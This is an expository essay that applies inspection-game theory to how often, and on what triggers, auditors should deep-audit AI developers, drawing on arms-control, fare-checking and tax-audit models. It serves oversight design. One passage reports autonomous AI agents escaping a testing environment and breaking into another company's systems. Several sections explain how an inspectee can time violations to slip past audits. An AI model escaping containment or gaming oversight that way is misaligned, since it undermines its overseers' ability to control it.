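# Random or triggered deep audits: what inspection games predict about deterrence

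## The basic inspection game and the choice it poses

An inspection game is a mathematical model of a contest between an inspector, who checks whether another party follows a rule, and an inspectee, who stands to gain by breaking it. The inspector lacks the staff, time or money to check everything, and has to anticipate how the inspectee will respond to that limit. The first serious models date from the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms-control inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the standard survey, describes their later use in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance, and *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) adds tax audits and fare dodging.

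An AI developer can pose the same problem. Suppose a company has promised to test each new model for dangerous capabilities before its own engineers start using it. Testing takes weeks and a rival is close behind, so the company secretly skips the test on one model. Its public model still does well on the standard questions, and its quarterly safety form has every box ticked. The company passes these routine checks, which are cheap, fixed tests or reports required of every inspectee, because it knows exactly what they contain. Finding the skipped test would take a deep audit, a costly investigation with wide access that can establish whether a violation occurred. Auditors would have to read internal logs, interview staff and question the unreleased model.

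Deep audits are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and public products. Access can be limited even after a serious incident. Autonomous OpenAI agents once escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand, and they could not query the main model involved (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026). An auditor who can do only a few deep audits a year has to decide when to do them.

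### Four outcomes, none of them stable

The simplest version of the game has one inspector, here the auditor, and one inspectee, here the developer. The auditor chooses whether to carry out a deep audit, and the developer chooses whether to comply or violate. Each makes a single decision without first seeing the other's.

The developer gains g = 10 from a violation that nobody finds. If the auditor finds it, the developer forfeits that gain and loses a further L = 40 in fines, cancelled contracts and embarrassment. If there is a violation, a deep audit finds it with detection probability d = 0.8. The audit costs the auditor c = 1, and finding a violation is worth B = 12.5 to the auditor. These numbers are invented, and each party's payoffs are in its own units, so the auditor's payoffs need not be comparable with the developer's.

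| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Deep audit** | auditor −1, developer 0 | auditor +9, developer −30 |
| **No deep audit** | auditor 0, developer 0 | auditor 0, developer +10 |

Only the top right cell needs arithmetic. A violator under audit loses 40 with probability 0.8 and keeps 10 with probability 0.2, which averages −30. The auditor collects 12.5 with probability 0.8 and spends 1 on the audit, which leaves 9. The auditor's 0 in the bottom right omits the harm done by an undetected violation. Including that harm would lower both of the auditor's entries in the column by the same amount (B already includes any harm that a catch averts), so it would not change which action the auditor prefers.

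A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy. No pair of fixed choices in the table qualifies. If the auditor never looks, the developer violates and gets 10, but if the developer violates, the auditor does better by looking. If the auditor always looks, the developer complies, because 0 beats −30. But if the developer always complies, the auditor loses 1 by looking and gains nothing, so it stops looking and the developer violates again.

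This circle breaks only when one of the incentives behind it is missing. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) works out these exceptions for the same game between an AI model that answers questions and a second model that audits the answers. If violating brings no gain, the inspectee complies and the auditor never audits. If auditing takes no resources, the auditor always audits and the inspectee complies. If catching a violation is worth less to the auditor than the resources an audit takes, the auditor never audits and the inspectee violates. If the penalty is too weak to deter violations even when an audit is certain, the inspectee violates even while being audited.

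### How often the auditor must look

Neither party has a fixed choice to settle on, so each has to be unpredictable. A party using a mixed strategy chooses at random, with set probabilities. For example, the auditor might put one red ball and three white ones in a bag each quarter, draw one, and audit if it is red. Even if the developer knows how many balls of each colour are in the bag, it cannot predict the draw.

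Let p be the probability of a deep audit. The auditor then finds a violation with probability pd, and the developer's expected payoff from violating is

(1 − pd) × g − pd × L = g − pd(g + L).

Complying pays 0. Violating stops paying when the expression falls to 0, which happens at

p* = g / (d(g + L)).

This is the deterrence threshold, the lowest audit probability at which violating no longer gives the developer an expected gain. Here it is 10 / (0.8 × 50) = 0.25. At an audit probability of 0.20, a violation earns the developer 2 on average, at 0.25 it earns nothing, and at 0.26 it loses 0.4.

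Audit probability and detection probability d affect deterrence only through their product, the overall chance that a violation is detected. That chance must reach g / (g + L), or 0.2, so a weaker audit has to be used more often. At d = 0.5 the required audit probability rises to 0.4, and below d = 0.2 even auditing every time is not enough. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same ratio, gain over gain plus sanction, for a state that has signed an arms-control treaty.

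The same probability can describe coverage within a single company. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data-protection controls and spots a deficiency in an inspected control with probability 0.8. The auditor therefore finds any given deficient control with probability 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three annual audits. If neglecting a control carried the stakes in the table above, inspecting 5 of the 20 controls would be just enough to deter it.

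The formula is only as accurate as the auditor's estimate of g, and the developer has no reason to reveal the true value. If the true gain is 20, the threshold is about 0.42. If the auditor believes the gain is 10 and stays at 0.25, the developer makes an average profit of 8 on each violation.

### How often the developer violates anyway

An audit probability of 0.25 would be enough to deter. Whether an auditor who weighs each audit on its merits will actually supply it depends on how many violations there are to find. Let q be the probability that the developer violates. A deep audit then brings in q × d × B on average and costs c, so it breaks even at

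q* = c / (dB),

which here is 1 / (0.8 × 12.5) = 0.1. If fewer than one developer in ten violates, the auditor saves money by staying at home. If more do, the auditor wants to look every time. Only at exactly 0.1 is the auditor content to let a lottery decide, just as the developer is content to do so only when the audit probability is exactly 0.25. Those two numbers together are the game's one equilibrium.

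With 100 developers in this position, the auditor carries out 25 deep audits, at a total cost of 25. Ten developers violate, and on average 2.5 of them face an audit and 2 are caught. Those two catches are together worth 25, exactly the cost of the audits. The other eight violators go undetected.

Few executives decide at random whether to break a rule, and the equilibrium does not require them to. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) treats the probabilities as shares of a population. A violation probability of 10% then means that one inspectee in ten violates, and each violator may have made a firm decision to do so.

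Avenhaus compared the theory with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. A fare dodger saves the fare if not checked and pays the fine instead of the fare if caught, so the threshold is the fare divided by the fine. Munich's actual rate of checks was close to that. In equilibrium, the fines should then have covered the cost of the inspectors, but they brought in only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests this was partly because the checks were not truly random. Habitual dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check them, and the inspectors made too little allowance for how much passengers differ in when and how often they travel.

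### What a heavier penalty does

If a regulator tries to lower the violation rate of 0.1 by raising the fine L from 40 to 90, the deterrence threshold halves to 10 / (0.8 × 100) = 0.125. The violation rate stays at 0.1 because L does not appear in its formula, c / (dB).

At the old audit rate, the heavier penalty deters developers, and violations drop. Audits then find almost nothing, so the auditor does fewer of them. With fewer audits, violating becomes attractive again, and the violation rate climbs back to 0.1, where a deep audit is again worth its cost. Among 100 developers, the auditor now catches one violator instead of two.

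| Change to the running example | Audit probability | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Penalty L rises to 90 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Gain g rises to 20 | 0.42 | 0.10 |
| Audit cost c falls to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Detection d rises to 1 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

Tsebelis (1990), in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*, brought this result to wide attention and argued that the way to reduce crime in equilibrium is to change the payoffs of the police. Another player sets the chance of detection and will adjust it in response to changes in the game, so the ordinary intuition is wrong to treat it as fixed. Agarwal and colleagues encounter the same effect when they train AI models, since a harsher penalty for wrong answers weakens the auditing model's incentive to audit. They therefore adjust the rewards during training, which cut made-up answers on programming tasks by as much as 52%.

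The result is correct for the game as written, but it is easy to overstate. Weissing and Ostrom (1991) replied that it holds in some cases and fails in others, and the example here shows one limit. With g = 10 and d = 0.8, a penalty L below 2.5 cannot deter even when an audit is certain, so everyone violates. Raising L from 2 to 3 cuts the violation rate from 1 to 0.1, and only further increases have no effect. The Munich case shows another limit. There the inspector's side keeps the fines, so a higher fine also makes a catch more valuable. In Avenhaus's solution, the share of dodgers equals the cost of a check divided by the fine, so doubling the fine halves dodging. For an AI auditor, the equivalent question is whether the auditor gains anything from finding a violation, and whether that gain grows with the penalty.

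Ishikawa and Fontanari challenge the result in another way, by simulating finite populations of citizens and inspectors who copy peers with better payoffs. Chance eventually leads such a population to a state where either everyone offends or nobody does. Heavy penalties make the crime-free state more likely, and so do very light penalties that barely exceed the gain from offending. Intermediate penalties are the least effective. When inspectors are extremely rare, the penalty again loses its influence. The effect of penalties in these simulations may not apply to AI audits, because a handful of large developers with legal departments probably do not decide how to behave by copying whichever rival recently did best.

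### Promises and warning signs

So far, the auditor has decided each time whether an audit is worth the money. Under commitment, which game theorists also call inspector leadership, the auditor announces its audit probabilities first and cannot back out of them. If it commits to a probability of 0.26, the developer does better by complying, and the violation rate falls from 0.1 to zero. Heavier penalties also become useful again, because they secure the same compliance with fewer audits. But when everyone complies, each audit costs 1 and finds nothing, so the auditor is always tempted to skip it. Patience may partly substitute for a binding promise. *Inspection games with long-run inspectors* (Andreozzi, 2010) shows that a forward-looking inspector facing a population of short-sighted offenders does as well as one who could commit.

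The basic game also gives the auditor no way to distinguish one developer from another before the audit. Real auditors have some information beforehand. A trigger is an observed sign, such as an alert, an odd report or a failed check, that raises the chance of a deep audit. Its quality depends on its hit rate, h, which is the chance that it fires when there is a violation, and its false-alarm rate, f, which is the chance that it fires when there is none. Statisticians call a false alarm a Type One error and a missed violation a Type Two error, and *Imperfect inspection games over time* (2002) applies the same terms to inspections themselves.

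Among the same 100 developers, ten of them violators, a trigger with h = 0.6 and f = 0.1 flags 6 of the violators and 9 of the 90 who comply. A flagged developer has a 40% chance of being a violator, against 10% for a developer picked at random, so a triggered deep audit is four times as likely to target a violator. Nine of the fifteen flagged developers are still innocent, and four violators are never flagged.

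False alarms can weaken deterrence as well as waste visits. In the arms-control version of the game that Avenhaus describes, inspection costs nothing, and the state complies if inspection is good enough. If an inspection can wrongly accuse a compliant state, which harms both sides, the inspector has a reason not to inspect, and the equilibrium again includes some violation.

An auditor who can choose targets at random or respond to warning signs needs an escalation rule, a stated policy that sets the probability of a deep audit after each possible observation. Under the simplest rule, the auditor ignores the signs and audits everyone with the same probability. Under another, the auditor does deep audits only where a warning sign, or trigger, appears. Under a third, the auditor gives developers with past violations more scrutiny, perhaps for years. The auditor could also publish a schedule,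 which gives up surprise but lets both sides prepare. The most common mixture of these rules is to audit after triggers while keeping a random floor, meaning some probability of a deep audit even when no trigger has appeared. For AI companies, Brundage and colleagues propose combining deep assessments at regular intervals with extra reviews after major changes or serious incidents, and continuous automated monitoring in between.

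## The case for random inspection: models from arms control

An auditor can pick its dates by lottery, although this appears to waste information by treating a developer with a worrying report like any other. The argument for doing so goes back to the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, when inspectors expected far more warning signs than they could follow up. Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues (1996), in *Inspection games in arms control*, identify a first phase of research on inspection games, from about 1961 to 1968, that concentrated on this treaty.

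### A hundred tremors and a handful of visits

A ban on underground tests is hard to police because an explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. According to the CIA's *Policing Nuclear Test Ban*, a good network of seismic stations would identify at least 90% of disturbances the size of a five-kiloton explosion, but would need unusually favourable conditions to identify a one-kiloton explosion. Even if the parties ignored everything below five kilotons, tremors that nobody could positively identify as earthquakes might prompt up to 100 demands for inspection a year.

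The two governments were bargaining over much smaller numbers. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, President Kennedy's science adviser Wiesner reported that the Soviet Union would accept at most 3 on-site inspections a year and that the United States insisted on at least 7. American officials had considered falling back to 5 or 6, but had no evidence that the Soviets would agree. The two sides also disagreed about what the number should depend on. In the State Department's 1963 *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, the Soviet diplomat Fedorenko complained that the United States still tied inspections to unidentified seismic events.

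With 100 suspicious tremors and 7 visits, 93 tremors would go uninspected. If Soviet planners could work out in advance which ones, they could hide a test among them. Choosing the visits by lottery prevents this. The inspector also has to spread out its visits, because one used in March is no longer available in October, and the Soviets can keep track of how many remain.

### How to spend one inspection

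Dresher (1962), of the American research institute RAND Corporation, modeled this as a game in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. The inspector may examine a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons coming off an assembly line or seismic tremors, over a fixed period or a series of known length. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, call Dresher's game the earliest known inspection game played over time.

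The inspectee sees every inspection as it happens, so it always knows how many remain. It can violate once, in a period of its choice, or not at all. If the inspector inspects in the period of the violation, the inspector wins 1 and the inspectee loses 1; otherwise the payoffs are reversed. If the inspectee never violates, both sides get 0.

The smallest interesting case has two periods and one inspection. Let p be the probability that the inspector uses its inspection in the first period. An inspectee who violates in the first period loses 1 with probability p and wins 1 otherwise, so its expected payoff is 1 − 2p.

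An inspectee who waits finds out whether the inspector has used its inspection. If it has, which happens with probability p, the inspectee can violate safely in the second period and get 1. If not, the inspector will certainly inspect in the second period, so the inspectee complies and gets 0. The expected payoff from waiting is therefore p.

The inspector minimizes the inspectee's best expected gain by making these two options equally valuable. Setting 1 − 2p = p gives p = 1/3, so the inspectee can expect to gain 1/3 from either option. If the inspector came early half the time, the expected gain from an immediate violation would fall to zero, but the expected gain from waiting would rise to 1/2.

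Larger versions of the game yield to the same reasoning, applied backwards from the end. Every period either finishes the game or leads to a smaller one, with one period fewer and perhaps one inspection fewer. von Stengel solved the whole family with one formula. Let n be the number of periods left, m the number of inspections left, and b the penalty factor, meaning the inspectee's loss from a violation that the inspector catches, divided by its gain from one that succeeds. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, and define

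s(n, m) = b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + C(n, 2) × b^(m−2) + … + C(n, m).

The inspector should then inspect in the current period with probability

p = s(n−1, m−1) / s(n, m).

With one inspection left, this simplifies to 1 / (n + b). When b = 1, it gives the 1/3 found above for two periods and 1/4 for three. If the first of three periods passes without an inspection, two periods remain, so the probability rises to 1/3. If the second also passes without one, the inspector is certain to come in the third. At the start, the chances that the inspection falls in the first, second or third period are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

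The same pattern holds for any number of periods. A single inspection is equally likely to fall in each period except the last, which is 1 + b times as likely as any other. The extra weight on the last period makes waiting less attractive. When b = 0, meaning a caught violator only has to stop, the extra weight disappears and p is m/n.

The formula also gives the inspectee's expected payoff, which for one planned violation is a share C(n−1, m) / s(n, m) of the gain from going undetected. If there were 100 suspicious tremors a year and the penalty equalled the gain, a state that timed its test well could expect 94% of the value of an undetected test under a quota of 3, and 86% under a quota of 7. If the penalty were ten times the gain, the figures would be 71% and 36%, so the four extra visits would reduce the state's expected payoff by 35 percentage points instead of 8.

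### What the inspector does not need to know

An inspector who doesn't inspect in March usually can't tell whether the state carried out a secret test that month. This would seem to be a serious problem, because the model is solved by working backwards through a chain of smaller games, and the inspector would seem to need to know which one it is in. That depends on whether the state has already carried out its one secret test or is still waiting.

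The probability p depends only on the periods left, the inspections left and the penalty factor, not on how many violations the inspectee has committed or still intends. With three periods, one inspection and a penalty factor of b = 1, an inspectee planning one violation commits it in the first period with probability 1/4, and one planning two starts in the first period with probability 5/12. The inspector's best probability of inspecting in that period is 1/4 in both cases.

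Two extreme cases make this easier to believe. In the first, the inspectee wanted only one violation and has already got away with it. There is nothing left to catch, so all inspection plans are equally good, and the inspector loses nothing by acting as though the violation were still to come. In the second, the inspectee wants to violate as often as it can. Each opportunity is gone once it passes, whether or not the inspectee used it, so the remaining game is the same either way. Dresher solved for the expected payoffs in both cases but did not work out the inspection probabilities. Von Stengel remarks that Dresher would most likely have noticed they were identical if he had.

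von Stengel extended the result to any number of violations with different rewards. The example he had in mind was a series of thefts of nuclear material, in which the theft that completes a bomb is worth the most. There is one condition, and he proved that it is necessary: the penalty must be proportional to what the violation would have gained. Under a flat fine, a small violation would have a high penalty factor and a large one a low factor. The right inspection probability would then depend on which violation came next, which is exactly what the inspector cannot see.

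The inspector's slow pacing also depends on the assumption that the game ends once a violation is caught. That fits cases where detection would end the treaty or bring the offender under much tighter surveillance. Ferguson and Melolidakis, in *On the Inspection Game*, solve a version in which play continues. A smuggler has truckloads of toxic waste and each day can either dump one in the river or pay to dispose of it legally. Being caught costs twice as much as legal disposal, but the smuggler can dump again the next day. With 20 days, 20 truckloads and a single inspection, the inspector should inspect on the first day with probability 1/2. In Dresher's game with 20 periods and b = 1, the corresponding probability is 1/21.

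The difference comes from what a violator can gain by waiting. In the dumping game, today's choice does not affect what the smuggler can do tomorrow, so the inspector only has to make dumping today as costly on average as legal disposal today. An AI developer that skipped a safety test would probably stay in business after an auditor found out, so how far Dresher's cautious pacing applies to it depends on how much closer its supervision would then become.

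### Announcing the odds

In the games so far, the inspector does not reveal its intentions, and some early violations happen even when it plays perfectly. These violations are worse than Dresher's payoffs suggest, because he counted a caught violation as a win for the inspector. In arms control, a caught violation is usually a loss for both sides, since the treaty has failed to keep the peace.

Suppose the inspector loses 1 from an undetected violation and 0.5 from a detected one. In the two-period game with b = 1, the inspector should still come early with probability 1/3, because that probability depends only on the inspectee's payoffs. But the inspectee now violates in the first period with probability 2/3, and the inspector's expected loss is 2/3.

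Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, found a way to do better by using an asymmetry between the two sides. The inspector can announce its inspection probabilities in advance, but the inspectee has promised to comply and so cannot openly threaten to cheat. Only the inspector can therefore commit first, as inspector leadership requires.

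To make the announcement credible, the inspector uses what von Stengel, following Maschler, calls a "roulette wheel". In each period the wheel determines whether an inspection takes place, with a probability that both sides can verify and a result that neither side knows in advance. The inspector can set the wheel to the probability it would have used anyway, here 1/3.

Violating immediately and waiting are then both worth 1/3 to the inspectee, so it is indifferent between them. If the inspector raised the probability of inspection slightly above 1/3, violating immediately would be worth slightly less and waiting slightly more, and the inspectee would certainly comply in the first period. Maschler assumed that an indifferent inspectee would choose whichever option was better for the inspector, and later authors derived this from the structure of the game. If the inspectee did anything else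 at 1/3, the inspector could force compliance by raising the probability very slightly, so the only stable outcome is compliance at 1/3 too.

With probability 1/3, the inspection takes place in that first period, and the inspectee then violates safely in the second. With probability 2/3, the inspection is still to come, and the inspectee complies to the end. The inspectee's expected gain remains 1/3, but the inspector's expected loss falls from 2/3 to 1/3, even though it inspects as often as before.

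von Stengel proved that this holds for any number of periods, inspections and intended violations. The inspectee complies for certain as long as at least one inspection remains, so no inspection ever finds anything, and only the binding wheel stops the inspector from skipping them. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, extend the leadership principle to inspections that can produce false alarms.

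The strongest argument for random inspection is that the inspector does not need an informant, a reliable alarm or a record of past behaviour. The inspector can publish the odds of an inspection without lowering them, as long as the actual dates stay unknown until the last moment. Arms control follows the same logic. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists random sampling of places, times and items among the standard measures, because a state must not know which items will escape inspection. It pairs random sampling with short notice, which gives the state less time to clear away evidence.

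Security agencies have also adopted the idea. *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues* (2025) describes work for the US Department of Homeland Security in which the defender's policy must be both random and announced, so that it steers the adversary towards a particular response. The paper notes that this is hard in practice because defenders know very little about how their adversaries value the possible outcomes. An inspector faces a milder form of this problem, since it needs a value for b before it can set the inspection probabilities.

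### When the quota runs out

Maschler's result guarantees compliance only while inspections remain. Once the inspector has used the last one, an inspectee who has kept count knows it can cheat for the rest of the year without being inspected.

In the running example, the auditor may carry out one deep audit of a developer each year, in a quarter chosen by lottery. The developer gains 10 from a violation if there is no audit and loses 30 on average if there is one, so the penalty factor is 3. Avenhaus and Krieger show that this averaging is valid as long as the developer loses on average from a violation under inspection. If detection were too weak to ensure that, the developer would be certain to violate at some point, and the auditor could do no better than treat all remaining periods alike.

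The table compares three ways to spend an average of one audit a year on a developer who is considering a single violation.

| Rule | Chance of an audit in each quarter | Developer's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| One audit, all quarters equally likely | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 7.5 |
| One audit, von Stengel's probabilities | 1/7, 1/7, 1/7, 4/7 | 4.3 |
| A separate draw every quarter | 1/4 each time, whatever happened before | 0 |

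Under the first rule, the developer waits for the audit and then violates. Three times out of four, the audit comes before the last quarter and the developer gains 10. If the audit hasn't happened by the last quarter, the developer complies and loses nothing. Under von Stengel's probabilities, the audit falls in the last quarter more often, which cuts the chance of an undetected violation from 3/4 to 3/7. If the developer can violate in every quarter after the audit, its expected gain doubles, to 15 under the first rule and 8.6 under von Stengel's.

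The third rule replaces the fixed quota with a fixed frequency. An audit in January does not make one in April any less likely, so there is never a safe time to violate. The audit probability of 0.25 equals the deterrence threshold from the basic game, so a violation gains nothing on average in any quarter. As an extension of the model, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could specify an overall frequency and a public randomizing device instead of a number of visits.

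The drawback is an uneven workload. With a separate draw each quarter, a given developer gets no visits in 32% of years and at least two in 26%. An auditor with many developers can absorb most of this variation because the developers' draws partly cancel out, but an auditor with only three would have to keep staff in reserve or break its promise in a busy year.

Avenhaus and Krieger doubt that randomising the number of inspections helps. They report that practitioners like the idea because the inspectee can never be sure that the last inspection is over. They test it in a game where the inspector sets the inspection dates in advance and the inspectee must violate exactly once. In the cases they solve, a fixed number of inspections and a random number with the same average give the inspectee the same payoff. They also reject the argument that an inspectee could simply wait for the last inspection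 and then violate, because this is not an equilibrium strategy in any of the games they cover.

The disagreement depends on whether the inspectee can still decide to comply. Suppose the developer in the first row of the table had to violate at some point in the year. If it waited and the audit had not happened before the last quarter, it would have to violate under audit and lose 30. Its expected gain would be 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 30 = 0, the same as under separate draws. Waiting is profitable for a real developer because it can drop its plan when an audit becomes too likely.

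In Dresher's original game, an inspectee who always waited would give the inspector a reason to save every visit for the end, and waiting would stop working. An inspector bound by published odds cannot adjust in this way, so waiting for the quota to run out is a good plan for a developer. The auditor should therefore commit to a frequency rather than a quota if its budget allows.

Keeping inspections secret can also solve this problem. Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a version in which the inspectee fixes its plan at the start and learns nothing about inspections as they happen. With two periods, one inspection and b = 1, the inspectee's expected gain drops from 1/3 to 0. In the AI example, one audit in a randomly chosen quarter, with each quarter equally likely, would then be enough to deter, provided the developer could not tell whether it had happened. A remote check of stored logs might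 meet that condition, but the developer would notice a team interviewing its staff. Short-notice visits, which *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends for other reasons, do not provide this secrecy because they conceal an inspection only until it begins.

### Dividing effort among several inspectees

An auditor responsible for several developers has to decide whom to inspect as well as when. It could send its whole team to one company chosen by lottery, or divide its time among all of them. In *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, Avenhaus and Kilgour (2003) studied this choice for an inspector with limited resources who is trying to deter two independent inspectees and whose inspections sometimes miss violations. They had in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

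Whether an inspector should choose targets at random depends on how the chance of detection grows with effort. If each additional week of inspection adds more to that chance than the last, the inspector should concentrate on one inspectee chosen at random. If each week adds less, the inspector should divide its effort evenly among the inspectees, without a lottery.

For example, let x be the effort spent auditing a developer, where 1 is a full audit team. Suppose the team finds a violation with probability x², so half a team finds only one violation in four. Sending the full team to one of two developers, chosen by coin toss, gives each a detection chance of 0.5, while splitting the team gives each only 0.25. If the probability is instead the square root of x, half a team finds 71% of violations, so splitting is better. With the stakes of the running example, each developer must face an overall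 detection chance of 0.2. The table shows how much of a team the auditor needs for this.

| Chance of detection | Whole effort on one developer, chosen at random | Effort split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| x² | 0.63 of a team | 0.89 of a team |
| Square root of x | 0.16 of a team | 0.08 of a team |

Deep audits of AI developers probably resemble the first row, at least in their early stages. Auditors have to get access, learn how a company stores its records and work out which questions to ask before they can find much. Reviews of standard documents may be closer to the second row, since readers tend to spot the most obvious gaps first. If so, an auditor should give every developer the same document review and choose by lottery which ones get a deep audit.

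Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that fixing the division of effort in advance can waste much of it. In the first row of the table, giving every company equal attention every year would require about 40% more staff for the same deterrence. A lottery with equal odds does not give companies equal attention, but it is fair in the sense that every company runs the same risk of a deep audit.

Their result assumes that the inspectees are independent, so that one's actions don't affect another's payoff. This is hardly true of rival AI developers. A company may be far more tempted to skip a safety test if it believes its competitors are skipping theirs, and the auditor would then have to deter the whole group at once. *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015) notes that few models include several inspectees, and develops one with many, in which each inspectee's payoff depends on what the others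 do.

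## The case for triggers: audit when the evidence calls for it

An auditor that chooses developers by lottery spends most of its effort on those that gave it no cause for concern. At the deterrence threshold in the running example, the auditor conducts 25 deep audits per period on 100 compliant developers and finds nothing. If an observation is more common among violators than among compliant developers, the auditor can save much of that effort by auditing only the developers where it appears. Economists worked this out for loans, insurance and income tax, where the observation is a report the inspectee writes, while arms-control theorists studied alarms, which come from a source other than the inspectee's own report.

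### Checking the books after bad news

Ball and Pekkarinen (2024) give the example of Cardiva Medical, which in 2017 bought assets from Interventional Therapies, a developer of medical devices, for $100,000 plus a 5% royalty on the sales of certain products. Cardiva keeps the sales records and must send the seller quarterly reports, and the seller may have an independent accountant audit the books. Cardiva would save five cents for every dollar of sales it left out of a report. Because audits cost money, the seller has to decide which reports warrant one.

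In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) studied the general problem of costly state verification, in which one party knows the outcome and the other can learn it only through an expensive audit.

Suppose a firm borrows money for a project that could earn anything from 0 to 100, and only the firm sees the result. If the repayment depended on an unaudited claim, the firm would always make the claim that cost it least, so every unaudited repayment has to be the same, say 40. A firm that earns less than 40 reports this, and the lender audits it and takes everything it earned. A firm that earned 70 gains nothing by claiming it earned 30, because the claim would trigger an audit that reveals the 70. The lender never audits a firm that repays the full 40, so if all results are equally likely, it audits 40% of the time.

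Townsend proved that the best contract has this shape when each report either always triggers an audit or never does. Ordinary debt has this shape, with bankruptcy as the audit. So does insurance with a deductible, since the insurer investigates only losses large enough to claim for.

Townsend also showed that auditing after every bad report is wasteful. If a lying firm loses everything when an audit exposes it, the lender can skip a few of these audits, save their cost and still leave the firm better off telling the truth. Townsend called this a major criticism of the simpler scheme, and pointed to bank examinations and tax audits as cases where inspection is partly random.

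### An announced cutoff for tax returns

Taxpayers, too, would like to report as little income as possible. Reinganum and Wilde (1985), in *Income tax compliance in a principal-agent framework*, compared two ways of choosing which returns to audit. Earlier models had assumed random audits, in which every return has the same chance of being audited. Under a cutoff policy, the tax office announces that it will audit every return reporting less than a certain income and none reporting more. They found that the cutoff policy weakly dominates random audits, meaning it does at least as well and sometimes better.

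Take 100 taxpayers, ten of whom earn $10,000, ten $20,000 and so on up to $100,000. The tax rate is 10%, so honest returns would bring in $550,000. The office can afford 40 audits, and an evader who gets caught pays the missing tax and nothing more.

With random audits, each return has a 40% chance of being audited. A taxpayer who reports no income then pays only 40% of the tax due on average, so everyone reports none. With a cutoff of $50,000, every return that reports less is audited. A taxpayer who earns $80,000 can safely report $50,000 and pay $5,000. A taxpayer who earns $30,000 could avoid an audit only by reporting $50,000 and paying $5,000 instead of $3,000, so that taxpayer gains nothing by lying and reports honestly.

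| | Random audits | Cutoff at $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Audits | 40 | 40 |
| False returns | 100 | 50 |
| Audits that uncover evasion | 40 | 0 |
| Tax collected | $220,000 | $400,000 |

The third row is odd because, under the cutoff rule, the office audits only the 40 poorest taxpayers, all of whom told the truth. The office knows that most of the sixty returns reporting exactly $50,000 are false, but it has promised not to audit them. The audits are useful because without them, richer taxpayers would report less than $50,000. Caltech's *The Tax Compliance*, a 1986 account of this research, makes the same point and adds that the office has to carry out the audits it threatens, even though none of them brings in money. A manager who judged auditors by how much evasion they uncovered would choose the worse rule.

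The cutoff is hard on the poor. A taxpayer with $100,000 pays an effective rate of 5% and is never audited. In their survey *Tax Compliance*, Andreoni, Erard and Feinstein (1998) accept that the rule makes taxes more regressive within any group to which it applies. They cite a result by Scotchmer that the system as a whole can still be progressive if the tax office sorts taxpayers into classes and sets a separate cutoff for each.

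Auditing every return below the cutoff makes sense in this example only because evasion carries no penalty. In Andreoni and colleagues' version, the office audits these returns with probability 1 / (1 + θ), where θ is the penalty per dollar of evaded tax. This is the deterrence threshold from the basic game with perfect detection. If θ is 4, the probability falls to 0.2, and the office collects the same $400,000 with 8 audits instead of 40. Eight random audits would still collect only $220,000.

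The advantage depends on a tight budget. With 20 audits and the same penalty, the office could audit one return in five at random and everyone would be honest. A cutoff of $100,000 would achieve the same result with 18 audits.

Both versions follow from an argument about who might send a given report. The office audits people who report $30,000 to stop richer people from doing the same. Suppose it audited reports of $60,000 more often than reports of $30,000. A rich evader would never report $60,000, because reporting $30,000 would save more tax at less risk. Only people who really earned $60,000 would report it, and auditing them would achieve nothing. So the chance of an audit should never rise with reported income. Andreoni and colleagues stress that the argument requires taxpayers to care only about average outcomes and penalties to be proportional to the evaded tax. A single cutoff is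 the best rule only if incomes also follow a suitable distribution.

### Random audits that depend on the report

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) lets the tax collector choose what people pay before an audit, what they pay after one and how likely an audit is, as long as no one receives money on balance. The best schemes use random audits, with a probability that falls as reported wealth rises. Some honest people also get a refund after an audit.

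The refund reduces the number of audits needed. Suppose taxpayers are worth 10, 20 or 30, and the collector wants an average of 10, 15 and 18 from them respectively. It takes everything from anyone it catches lying. In *Tight Samurai Accountant*, Kattwinkel and Preusser (2025) derive conditions for this model that determine the lowest audit probabilities that keep everyone honest.

| Reported wealth | Payment without an audit | Chance of an audit | Payment after an audit confirms the report |
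|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 16.7 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 30 | 18 | 0 | no audit |

A taxpayer worth 30 who reports 20 pays 16.7 nine times out of ten and loses all 30 the tenth time, for an average of 18, which is also what telling the truth costs. Without the refund, a report of 20 would cost 15 whether or not an audit followed, and the collector would have to audit such reports with probability 0.2. With the refund, the collector can charge more when there is no audit, because only honest taxpayers get the extra back on average. It therefore needs half as many audits.

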